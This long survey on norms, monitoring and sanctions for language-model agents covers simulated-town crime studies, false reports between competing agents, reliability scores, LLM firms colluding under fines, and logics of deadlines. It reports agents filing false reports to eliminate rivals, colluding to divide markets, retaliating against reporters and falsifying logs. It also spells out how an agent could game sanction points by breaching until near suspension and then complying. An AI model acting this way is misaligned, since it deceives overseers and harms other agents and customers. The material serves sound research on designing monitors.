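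The first study, of 21 runs, tested regimentation. A complete ban on crime blocked 87 attempts, and no crimes took place. Runs without any enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes. Runs in which every action was signed but nothing was enforced averaged 8.7, a small difference given that individual runs without enforcement ranged from 0 to 33. One of the three towns under the complete ban still collapsed when agents ran out of energy. In other runs, the rule allowed a limited number of each crime. The agents never exceeded these limits, but in one run they used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A ban that covers only the most common offence may therefore shift agents to another.

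In the second study, of 26 runs, the researchers made crime more profitable and added sanctions. The ban again held, with 37 refused attempts. Sanctions did not appear to reduce crime, but this was a poor test because agents could report crimes only at the police station and few made the trip. Over five runs each, there were 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 when proof came from witnesses and 260 when it came from the signed record. Agents reported 16 per cent of the crimes in the witness condition and 4 per cent in the record condition.

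The third study let agents file reports from anywhere, and they reported about a third of the crimes. With the signed record, 36 of 39 reports were proven, or 92 per cent, and the other three matched no crime. With witnesses, 21 of 50 were proven, or 42 per cent. The researchers largely built this gap into the simulation, so it is weak evidence of how reliable agents are as witnesses. In the witness condition, each report that matched a crime succeeded or failed by chance, based on the rates at which police in New South Wales clear up such crimes. In the record condition, every such report succeeded.

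Agents committed 154 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 118 in the runs with the record, and the record condition had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. The researchers had told the agents in the record condition that a reported crime is always proven, so this announcement may have reduced crime as much as the proof itself did.

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the third study. Its profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Anchor and the other offenders also committed 32 crimes in revenge against agents that had reported them.

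Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that more certain proof deterred the other agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11, but not Anchor. Their totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, although this could easily be chance. Anchor's persistence doesn't show that language-model agents ignore sanctions in general. It was following its instructions, and by the researchers' rough estimate, intimidation still brought a net gain on average in both conditions.

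### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, an honest program checked every action and judged every report. The fourth study, of 20 runs, divided the agents among three organisations. In half the runs, the organisation that owned Anchor hosted the platform, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and ruled on complaints. In the other half, each organisation checked the shared record for itself. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and no organisation ruled on complaints against its own agents.

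The researchers then scripted one organisation to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log and filed a false report against an innocent agent every four game hours.

| Enforcement | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None filed |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, everyone honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

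The dishonest host also rejected all 42 of the agents' complaints. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half of them against agents of its own organisation. The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes follow from the design, because the cheating organisation had no say over its own agents' actions when the record was shared. A central log with an honest host worked as well as the shared record.

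The victims of the dishonest host kept reporting and did not strike back, although the researchers had expected them either to stop reporting or to retaliate. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. If A's owner ran the only log and falsified it, B's owner could not count on B to notice.

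The shared record has weaknesses that the study did not test. Because the other organisations must accept every action, each of them can veto its rivals' legitimate work, but the scripted cheat never did so. The researchers also did not try a case in which two organisations conspire against the third.

Across the four studies, the CoordX rule blocked all 341 attempted crimes in the 18 runs with a complete ban. This confirms that the software worked, but the agents had no means of attacking it. The evidence on sanctions is weaker because it comes from a single Grok model, one dominant offender and three to five runs per condition. Two of the three authors designed the protocol under test, and all three designed its system of rules. To address this conflict of interest, they preregistered the studies, reported every run and published their code and data.

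### Competitors that file false reports

A signed record can prove that an agent posted an advertisement, but not that the advertisement is deceptive. Somebody has to judge whether it is, and a platform with many agents may rely on them to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt studied what happens when some of those agents are dishonest.

The researchers used three environments. In the first, marketing agents competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, chatbot services answered the same request in pairs, and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. To produce bad agents without telling them to misbehave, the researchers trained a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code.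 In other runs, they made agents bad by instructing them to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints about misusing reports.

At first, any report removed its target immediately. The agents trained on bad data broke the norms more often than the good ones, even though their instructions told them to comply. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate a competitor, though nobody had trained them to do this. The main findings were the same with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and increasing the number of agents made no clear difference.

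In the fishing environment, most of these agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a fishing company gains most from removing competitors that overfish, whereas a marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, honest or not. But fishing agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the companies were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if the judge, GPT-5 mini, had not flagged its target. That judge tends to miss breaches, so some of the "false" reports may have been correct.

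A and B have less reason to behave this way. If the monitor suspends B, A loses the agent that answers its questions. The danger would grow if a third agent joined the team and competed with B for work.

### Scoring the reliability of reporters

A platform can counter false reports by having a language model check each report and removing the target only if the model confirms the breach. However, a bad agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty, and the platform has to pay for every check. Ye and Steinhardt therefore also tried removing the reporter whenever a check failed. This deters false reports but punishes honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

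Their preferred solution is to give each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + penalty for false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's reliability is added to the target's suspicion score. Once suspicion reaches 2/3, the monitor checks the case, updates the reliability of every agent that contributed a report and resets the suspicion to zero. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

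In the simpler version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. In the escalating version, the first adds 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. For an agent that has filed only false reports, the scores are:

| False reports | Reliability, simple version | Reliability, escalating version | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3, escalating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6 |
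| 2 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/21 | 36 |

Suppose a third agent, C, falsely reports B. The monitor checks, finds nothing and lowers C's reliability to 2 / (3 + 3), or 1/3. C's next report adds only 1/3 to the target's suspicion, so the monitor does not check it unless another report supports it. If that report is also found to be false, C's reliability falls to 2 / (3 + 3 + 6), or 1/6, and it would take four such reports to trigger a check. False reports reduce C's influence but do not exclude C from the system.

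Escalation limits how many false reports a dishonest agent can mix with true ones. Under the simple version, an agent can keep its reliability at 2/3 or above as long as no more than a third of its reports are false, so it could include 100 false reports in 300. The escalating version would allow only nine.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five methods in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. They scored each method on how well it removed agents that broke a norm while sparing those that did not. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

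| Response to a report | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the target immediately | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check every report and remove the reporter if it is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Use reliability scores, simple version | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Use reliability scores, escalating version | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating version was first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it needed less checking than the method that checks every report. Removing false reporters gave the best results in five settings, mostly where the researchers had encouraged agents to abuse the reports. Removing them gave the worst result of all among chatbots trained on bad data, because honest agents and the small model that checks them also make mistakes. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with escalating scores.

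The scores probably work by discounting unreliable reporters rather than making them more reliable, since agents could see who had been removed but received no direct feedback about whose reports the monitor had checked. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to manipulate the checking model itself, and their mathematical analysis does not cover groups that coordinate their reports.

Escalation can also hurt honest agents over time. Suppose C reports only real breaches, but the checking model wrongly rejects one report in ten. C's reliability falls to about 0.60 after 30 checked reports, already below a newcomer's, and to about 0.36 after 100, so its reports carry less weight the more breaches it reports. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would have to let old rejections expire, which would also let false reporters regain their reliability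 by waiting.

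## Sanctions and sanction points

Once the monitor confirms that B ignored a question, it gives B a sanction point. A point is only an entry in a record, so whether it makes B answer the next question depends on what the points lead to, how often the monitor awards them and how much work B saves by staying silent.

### Sanctions, repairs, retaliation and prices

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) distinguish a sanction from other reactions by its main aim, which is to promote compliance. Reactions with other aims can look the same to an observer.

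A repair undoes the damage. If B overwrites A's file, restoring the old version is a repair, while the sanction point is meant to stop B from doing it again. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) treat repair and sanction as separate parts of a norm. In their example, somebody who drops litter in a plaza can repair the breach by picking it up. A second norm gives the litterer a few time steps to do so and imposes a fine only if the litter is still there afterwards.

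Compensation can both make up for a loss and encourage compliance. In one of Nardin and colleagues' examples, three neighbours sell their solar power together because a large supply earns a higher price. Mary neglects her panel, it fails, and all three get a lower price. If the other two make Mary compensate them, they recover their loss and give her a reason to service the panel.

In *A cognitive model of punishment*, Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte (2010) distinguish three motives for hurting an offender. An avenger is responding to a past injury and wants the offender to suffer and onlookers to see it. A punisher may want to discourage a repeat. A sanctioner also wants the offender to understand that a norm exists and that the offender has broken it, so that the offender later complies out of respect for the norm as well as fear. Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and colleagues (2011) describe simulated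 agents that can both punish and sanction, and adjust how much of each they impose.

If A stops answering B because B ignored A, an observer can't easily tell A's motive, and A is now breaking Norm 1 too. A designer can't inspect motives, but can require any agent that imposes a sanction to state the norm and the breach. Recording a reason with each sanction point meets this requirement, unlike the unexplained silence in Wynn and colleagues' debates.

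A parking fee buys the right to park, whereas a driver who pays a parking fine has still parked illegally. An agent that compares only amounts ignores this difference. If B would lose less by taking a sanction point than by answering, B can treat the point as a fee for skipping the question. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* treats sanctions essentially as fines and assumes that any two can be compared, as amounts of money can. This makes calculation possible but leaves out what distinguishes a fine from a fee.

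Agents can treat a fine as a price without harm if the designer accepts that they will break the norm whenever the breach is worth more to them than the fine. If the designer wants the breaches to stop, the sanction needs features that a price lacks. For example, it can increase with each breach, or the breach can stay on the agent's record after the agent pays.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin and colleagues illustrate the main kinds with an energy market, in which brokers buy power from a provider and sell it to households and factories:

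| Kind | In the energy market | For A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The regulator fines a provider 1 to 5 per cent of its monthly profit | B loses part of its computing budget |
| Reputational | Customers tell others that a broker is unreliable | Other teams can see how many questions B has ignored |
| Exclusion | The regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days | The monitor suspends B |
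| Reward | Neighbours thank George for supplying power in a friend's place | B gets extra budget for prompt answers |

Fines and suspensions affect the offender directly, while a bad reputation affects it through other agents' later decisions about whom to deal with. Reputation therefore has little force when those agents have no alternative. In the energy market, a broker let down by its provider has to sue because no other provider in the region can supply enough power. A is in a similar position, since only B works on B's half of the program. Reputation also depends on agents reporting honestly, which competitors may not do.

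Rewards give an agent a reason to make its behaviour visible, whereas penalties give it a reason to hide it. However, the team must reward every answer, including those that B would have given anyway, and B may send trivial answers to collect the reward.

The form of a sanction also depends on how the agent works. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that designers can subtract a penalty from the reward of a program that learns by trial and error, and can also penalise the recent steps that led to the breach. In the simulations it describes, collusion between pricing programs of this type fell sharply as the penalty rose and almost vanished when the penalty was large. With a language-model agent, the system can reject the output and make the agent try again under stricter limits, or lower a score that decides which valuable jobs the agent gets.

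### When a breach stops paying

As the example of the unbought ticket showed, a breach pays if the gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of being caught. *Institutional AI* gives the corresponding condition for deterrence. Suppose an agent expects to earn π_N by complying and π_C by breaking the norm, so that the gain from the breach is Δπ = π_C − π_N. Let p be the chance that the breach leads to a sanction, and S the loss that the sanction causes. Complying is at least as good as the breach if π_N ≥ π_C − pS, which is the same as

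pS ≥ Δπ

If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent, so a cautious designer would aim for more. The condition rests on several assumptions:

- The agent weighs gains against losses. Anchor, which committed most of the crimes in the simulated town, did not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that its reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict, which its profile told it to create, and not as a cost. They suggest that deterring language-model agents may depend more on what the agents are told to want than on what happens to them.
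- The agent knows p and S. A heavy sanction does not deter an agent that wrongly believes nobody is watching.
- The agent still exists when the sanction arrives. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a system typically creates a language-model agent for one task and then discards it, which leaves nothing to sanction.
- The gain and the loss cover the same period. *Institutional AI* compares the gain per round with the chance of a sanction within a monitoring window. If the window lasts five rounds and a firm breaks the norm in all of them, the expected loss has to outweigh five rounds of gains.
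- Complying is safe. If the monitor also sanctions compliant agents with probability q, complying costs qS, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence even if the monitor catches every real breach.

Sanctions can still be useful where these assumptions fail. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, predicts that some agents will keep no memory between sessions and some operators will not respond. Limiting how often such an agent can act slows the harm it does even if the agent learns nothing, which is containment rather than deterrence. A sanction can also alert the operator, who can repair or replace the agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents.

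Designers also have to estimate the gain, which may differ between agents and change over time. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz argue in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that uncertain environments make it hard to specify norms that will work in every situation. They propose a mechanism that changes the sanctions automatically while the system runs.

### Three points and a suspension

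Suppose A's questions have become harder and B saves 2 units of work by ignoring one. The monitor detects half of the breaches and gives B a point for each one it detects. On the third point, B is suspended and loses 9 units, then starts again with no points.

Each point is a third of the way to a suspension, so it costs B 9/3 = 3 units on average. B receives a point for only half of the questions it ignores, so the average cost of ignoring one is

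0.5 × 9/3 = 1.5

This is less than the 2 units that B saves, so ignoring questions pays. B can ignore six questions on average before it is suspended, which saves 12 units and costs 9. To remove the gain, the suspension would have to cost 12 units. The team could also improve the monitoring or suspend B sooner:

| Scheme | Average cost of ignoring a question |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 |
| The suspension costs 12 units | 2 |
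| The monitor detects two-thirds of breaches | 2 |
| The second point brings the suspension | 2.25 |

If the monitor also gave B a point for one in ten of the questions that B answered, ignoring a question would add only 0.4 points more than answering it. The loss from the suspension would then have to be 15 units.

These averages assume that B keeps ignoring questions at the same rate and stays long enough to be suspended. An agent near the end of its task won't stay that long. Suppose B has no points and expects only two more questions, which it can ignore to save 4 units. Even if the monitor catches it both times, B finishes with two points and no suspension, so even a suspension penalty of 1,000 units would not deter it.

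If B already has two points when a third question arrives, ignoring it would save 2 units but carry a 50 per cent chance of a 12-unit suspension. The expected loss is 6 units, so B answers. An agent that can see its own record does well to ignore questions until it has two points and then answer everything. On average it ignores four questions, saves 8 units and is never suspended. Four ignored questions matter little among hundreds, but an agent with only four questions left may answer none of them.

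The team can close this gap by penalising every point immediately. A fine of 4 units per point costs B an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 units per ignored question, the same as the 12-unit suspension, and it applies equally to the first breach and the last. However, an agent can more easily treat a flat fine as a price for breaking the rule. The team could combine a fine for each point with a suspension for the third, or carry B's points over to the next agent that the same owner sends.

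### Points that expire or can be earned back

Permanent points are harsh on agents that stay for a long time. If the monitor wrongly gives B a point for one in every hundred answers, B will be suspended about once every 300 questions even if it answers them all. Letting points expire reduces this risk, but it also lets agents keep committing breaches without being suspended. If each point lasts for 20 questions, B can ignore questions until it has two points, wait for one to expire and start again. It could ignore about three or four of every 20 questions indefinitely.

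An agent can also reduce its sanctions by behaving well. In the scheme that *Institutional AI* tested, a firm earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row. It can hold up to three credits, which lapse over a ten-round window, and spending one lowers its fine by one level. No relief is available while one firm still dominates a product. Relief gives an offender a reason to change its behaviour, since a firm that already loses all its profits to fines would otherwise gain nothing by complying.

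If sanction points are too easy to cancel, an agent can repeatedly breach a norm and then clear its points. Suppose two correct answers in a row cancel one of B's points. B ignores a question and, if caught, answers the next two. It is caught half the time, so on average it answers one question for each one it ignores. B therefore ignores half of all questions and never has more than one point. If cancelling a point took 18 answers, B could ignore only one question in ten this way.

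A system with escalating sanctions also has to distinguish agents that refuse to comply from agents that malfunction. In Yan and colleagues' bottle-filling plant, the plant's agent stops sending orders to the filling station after five violations in a row and calls for a manual repair. *Deliberative Curation* would first quarantine an agent whose errors seem to come from a software bug. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, the ordinary sanctions apply, so its owner can't use a bug as a permanent excuse.

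### Planning with penalty points

In the scheme for A and B, every breach adds one point. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) let the designer give each norm its own penalty, and the agent uses the total when it plans. The designer writes the norms in a policy language, states which ones override others, and assigns 1 to 3 points to each obligation or prohibition. A translator turns this into a logic program. A solver then searches for plans, works out which norms apply at each step, adds up the points for every norm a plan breaks, and returns the best plan.

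In their main test, a self-driving car drives on a street map with 14 locations. It receives 2 sanction points for rolling past a stop sign and 3 for entering a street marked "Do not enter". The car may exceed the speed limit by up to 5 mph. For larger excesses on slower roads, it receives 1 point if it is less than 10 mph over, 2 points from 10 to 19 mph and 3 points from 20 mph. If one action breaks two norms, the car receives both penalties.

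The car's controller chooses between two modes. In non-emergency mode, the car looks for the plan with the fewest points and uses travel time only to break ties. In emergency mode, it minimises time first and then points. For the same trip, the two modes gave these plans:

| Mode | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | 0 | 67 |

In emergency mode, the car entered the forbidden street and drove at least 30 mph over the limit on all four stretches of road. In non-emergency mode, it took a longer route and waited for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan also shows a weakness in the penalty scale, which ends at 3 points, so driving 60 mph over the limit incurs no more points than driving 20 mph over.

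Unlike the utilities of Shams and colleagues, these points can't be traded off, because neither mode sets how much time a point is worth. In non-emergency mode, the car would accept any delay to avoid a single point. In emergency mode, it would incur any number of ordinary points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan also describe a compromise, in which the car looks for the plan with the fewest points among those that arrive within a time limit.

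On the original scale, failing to stop for pedestrians carried a penalty of only 3 points, so an emergency could have justified driving through them. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raised the penalty for endangering people to 50 points and added a rule that rejects any plan with such a penalty. This rule is what protects the pedestrians, and the 50 points only identify the norms it applies to. The rule also avoids the problem of the poisoned water in the earthquake example.

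The researchers compared their framework with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "risky" agents take the plan with the fewest steps and ignore the norms. In one scenario, the risky car drives on when people are crossing the road. The car using the researchers' framework stops for them even in an emergency, though it speeds before and after. The risky car's plans were shorter in six of the 13 traffic scenarios because it did not stop for pedestrians or school buses.

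In 14 scenarios set in a building with locked doors, the new framework found each plan in less than half a second, while the old one took 2.3 to 3.4 seconds. In traffic, where the new framework had to choose a speed for every stretch of road, it took 3.6 to 18.6 seconds, compared with less than 2 for the old one. Its time fell to between 2.6 and 6 seconds after the researchers made it skip norms about actions that were physically impossible at the time.

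These tests show that, on small maps, the plans change with the penalties, but the penalties are only illustrative. Like the method of Shams and colleagues, the framework treats every breach as certain to be penalised.

### Sanctions against collusion

A and B's norms are meant to make them cooperate. The experiment in *Institutional AI* used sanctions to stop its agents from cooperating, because their cooperation harmed their customers.

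Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. Each firm had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in a different product. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models come to divide markets this way without being told to.

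The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, no rule applied. In the second, the instructions included a written prohibition on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned firms that they might be monitored but attached no penalty. In the third, an ordinary program checked the public market data for signs of collusion, and another imposed sanctions according to a published set of rules:

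1. A warning, which costs nothing.
2. A fine of 35 per cent of the round's profit, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. Suspension from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expired after a time, and firms could reduce their fines through the credits described above. Each round, both firms received a notice of what the program was monitoring, each firm's standing and how to recover.

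Lin and colleagues' market provides figures for checking the fines against the deterrence condition. A product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Two competing firms would each earn about 1,444 a round. If they divided the market perfectly, each would earn 1,800, a gain of 356. The lowest fine would take 630 of the 1,800, so it removes the gain if a firm has at least a 56 per cent chance of paying it in any given round. The highest fine would take all 1,800, so a chance of about 20 per cent is enough.

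The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. The researchers ran each of these six configurations 15 times, for 90 runs per condition. They measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the levels expected under competition. They placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

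| | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played against itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

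This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed a norm once it was told the rule. But their newcomer could follow the norm and still reach its goals, whereas a firm that stopped dividing the market gave up profit, its only goal. The models also differed. A plain instruction may be enough when complying barely interferes with the agent's goals, but it gives a profit-maximising agent no reason to give up profit.

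The threat of sanctions alone did not make the firms comply. The program imposed at least one sanction or other enforcement measure in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. The first measure took effect around the fifth round on average. The program imposed only 12 suspensions and rejected another 244 because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. This was probably sensible, because suspending one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them.

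The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also gave firms regular feedback and advice to diversify across products, which the written prohibition did not. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the two effects.

The researchers looked for the same signs of collusion as the monitor. A firm could therefore have learned to make some of each product, and so appear competitive, while keeping total output low and prices high. Profits were 16 per cent lower than in the condition without rules, but the fines may account for part of that difference. Prices and total output would be better evidence of whether customers benefited.

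## Deadlines: when an obligation is broken and how much time to allow

Norm 1 gives B a set number of steps to answer. Without that limit, B could always still answer later, so even a long log of its silence would not prove that B had broken the norm, unless something made an answer permanently impossible, such as somebody deleting B. A prohibition does not have this problem. One edit to A's file breaks Norm 2, and nothing that happens later can change that.

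If an obligation has a deadline, the log up to that deadline is enough to determine whether the obligation was broken. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, give the example of a seller who has one day to provide a receipt to a buyer who has paid. By the next day, the buyer knows whether the seller has broken the norm.

Some obligations have no deadline. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, mention a borrower who promises to repay a loan at some point and must pay interest every year until then. Nobody can show that the borrower has broken the promise to repay, but a missed interest payment is easy to prove because it was due in a particular year. The interest also gives the borrower a reason to repay the loan.

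### A logic of deadlines

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, defined an obligation with a deadline by specifying when a breach occurs. They wrote O(ρ ≤ δ) for an obligation to bring about ρ before δ arrives. In their logic, every moment has one past and many possible futures. The obligation holds if there is a breach in every future in which δ arrives before ρ:

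O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬V))

Here E means "in some possible future", U means "until" and V means that there is a breach. Under the formula, in every possible future where ρ stays false until the deadline δ arrives, there is a breach at that moment. The deadline can be any condition, such as "it is step 5" or "the team releases the program".

Suppose agent A asks agent B a question at step 0, and B must answer by step 5. If B answers at step 3, there is no breach. If B has not answered by step 5, the breach occurs at that step, and an answer at step 7 does not undo it.

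In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues (2005) added the agent to the definition, so that ρ counts only if the agent itself brings it about. In their example, somebody has to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, and a co-author who is tired of waiting writes it instead. The person who owed the introduction has still not fulfilled the obligation. Similarly, if a third agent answers A's question, B still commits a breach at step 5, unless the norm lapses once A has an answer.

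They also found a flaw in the definition. If B is going to answer in every possible future anyway, no future contains a missed deadline and the formula is automatically true, so B has an obligation to answer even if nobody imposed one. Dignum and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which the deadline must arrive in every future and no breach can occur before it. If the agent acts in time, there is never a breach afterwards; otherwise, the breach begins at the deadline and lasts for ever.

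This only narrows the problem. The strict definition still gives B an obligation when B answers on time in every possible future, the deadline is certain to arrive, and B never commits a breach.

### Hard cases

A deadline that depends on an event may never arrive. Suppose A needs an answer from B before a release, and the team cancels the release. Under the simple definition, B has an obligation that it cannot break, because the moment for checking never comes. Under the strict definition, B has no obligation, because the deadline must be certain to arrive. This is awkward because the possibility of a cancellation would free B from answering even if the release went ahead. Dignum and colleagues mention another option, in which B must still answer at some point, but then, again, nobody can show that B has broken the obligation. A team can avoid the choice by adding a fixed time limit, as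 in "before the release or within 50 steps, whichever comes first".

A deadline may also have already arrived when the obligation begins. Both definitions treat this as an immediate breach, because an agent needs a step to act. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, however, allow norms with no time to comply, such as a hotel employee's duty to have the entrance unlocked when a guest is standing there. Such a norm can work in their model because actions there take no time, though real agents always need some time to act.

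Compliance can become impossible well before the deadline. Suppose B starts a test run at step 1 and cannot interrupt it until step 9. B is now certain to miss the deadline at step 5, but both definitions record the breach only at step 5. Dignum and colleagues note that a model with continuous time could establish the breach as soon as there was too little time left to act. But such a model needs different foundations, because Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that their definitions for discrete steps could not solve the problems that continuous time raises.

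With an early verdict, A could look for the answer elsewhere from step 1. But the monitor would need to know how long B's work takes, and the verdict would be wrong if the test run crashed at step 3 and left B free to answer. A safer rule would keep the breach at step 5 and require B to warn A as soon as B knows it will be late.

If A asks B for the contents of a file that no longer exists anywhere, B can never comply. Standard deontic logic excludes obligations to do the logically impossible, but both deadline definitions allow such obligations, and the agent breaches them as soon as the deadline arrives. *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen, 2006) moved the deadline logic into a framework that represents what agents can do, partly to deal with the principle that "ought implies can". The team could more simply count "the file is gone" as an answer.

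### What remains after the deadline

Customers who miss the date for paying a bill still have to pay it, whereas nobody wants a wedding cake after the wedding. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, use this contrast to separate the deadline from the end of the obligation. They write the rule that customers must pay within 30 days in three parts:

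- The obligation to pay starts when the invoice arrives and has no end date.
- Payment ends the obligation.
- If the obligation is still in force on day 31, there is a breach.

A customer who receives an invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 has no obligation from day 21, so there is no breach. A customer who never pays is in breach on day 31, still owes the money, and may owe a fine as well. The simple definition of Broersen, Dignum and colleagues fits the invoice, because the obligation survives the deadline. The obligation to deliver a wedding cake starts with the order and ends at the wedding, whether or not the baker delivers, so the strict definition fits it better.

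An obligation that remains in force after its deadline may have no new deadline. In the rules for the invoice, neither the late payment nor the fine has a deadline, so a customer who has already missed day 30 could put off both indefinitely. Governatori and colleagues note that lawmakers may need to set further deadlines for the sanctions, which leads to a cascade of obligations. If A still needs its answer after step 5, the team should set a new deadline for it.

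Governatori and colleagues also distinguish obligations to achieve something from obligations to maintain it. If a customer must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account, a breach can happen on any of those days, and the deadline only ends the obligation. Norm 2 works the same way. B must leave the file alone for as long as A claims it, so a breach can happen at any time and be detected without waiting for a deadline.

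### Two deadlines at once

Repeated obligations cause more trouble. Under the strict definition, a tenant who pays May's rent on time can never be in breach afterwards, even if they don't pay June's. Dignum and colleagues saw that each breach had to be tied to a particular obligation. A designer could do this by giving every obligation its own identifier, but Dignum and colleagues worried that identifiers would hide conflicts. Suppose an agent must pay a conference fee and then, after budget cuts, is forbidden to pay for any conference. Two unrelated identifiers would not show that these norms conflict.

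Mellema and Dignum instead label each breach with the norm, the agent and the time, so they can record a tenant breaking the same norm month after month. They also compare the number of payments with the number of deadlines, so a tenant who pays twice before the first deadline has also met the second.

However, their definition recognises an obligation only if no new breach of the same norm can occur before its deadline. In April, the tenant might still fail to pay for May, which would be a breach before June's deadline. The tenant therefore has no obligation to pay for June until they have paid for May or May's deadline has passed. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their framework covers only obligations that are currently "relevant".

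This may be good enough for rent, but it would not work for Norm 1. Suppose A asks one question at step 0 and another at step 2, and B has five steps to answer each. B would have no obligation to answer the second question until it answered the first or step 5 passed, although it might need to start work on the second immediately. Counting would not work either, because two answers to one question do not make up for leaving another unanswered. The NPL(s) program for Norm 1 avoids both problems by giving each question its own obligation and deadline.

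### When the other party can accept late performance

In all these definitions, a missed deadline is automatically a breach. Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, argues that this is too rigid for business contracts, where both sides usually want the deal to succeed. Lopes Cardoso draws on the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, under which a seller who misses the delivery date may still remedy the failure if this causes no unreasonable delay, and either party may give the other extra time. A buyer may also refuse goods that arrive too early, for example because storing them costs money.

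Lopes Cardoso therefore gives each obligation a time window, which opens at a *liveline* and closes at a deadline. Missing the window does not break the obligation. It only entitles the other party to object, and the outcome depends on what happens next:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The seller delivers within the window | Fulfilled |
| The seller delivers early and the buyer does not object before the window opens | Fulfilled |
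| The seller delivers early and the buyer objects before the window opens | Broken |
| The deadline passes and the seller delivers before the buyer objects | Fulfilled |
| The deadline passes and the buyer objects before the seller delivers | Broken |

The party owed the obligation can also respond more mildly, without declaring it broken. For example, a buyer can demand storage costs for an early delivery, and a seller can demand interest on a late payment. Under the convention, a buyer can still cancel for a reasonable time after learning of a late delivery if the delay was serious enough. The model simplifies this by ending the right to object at delivery.

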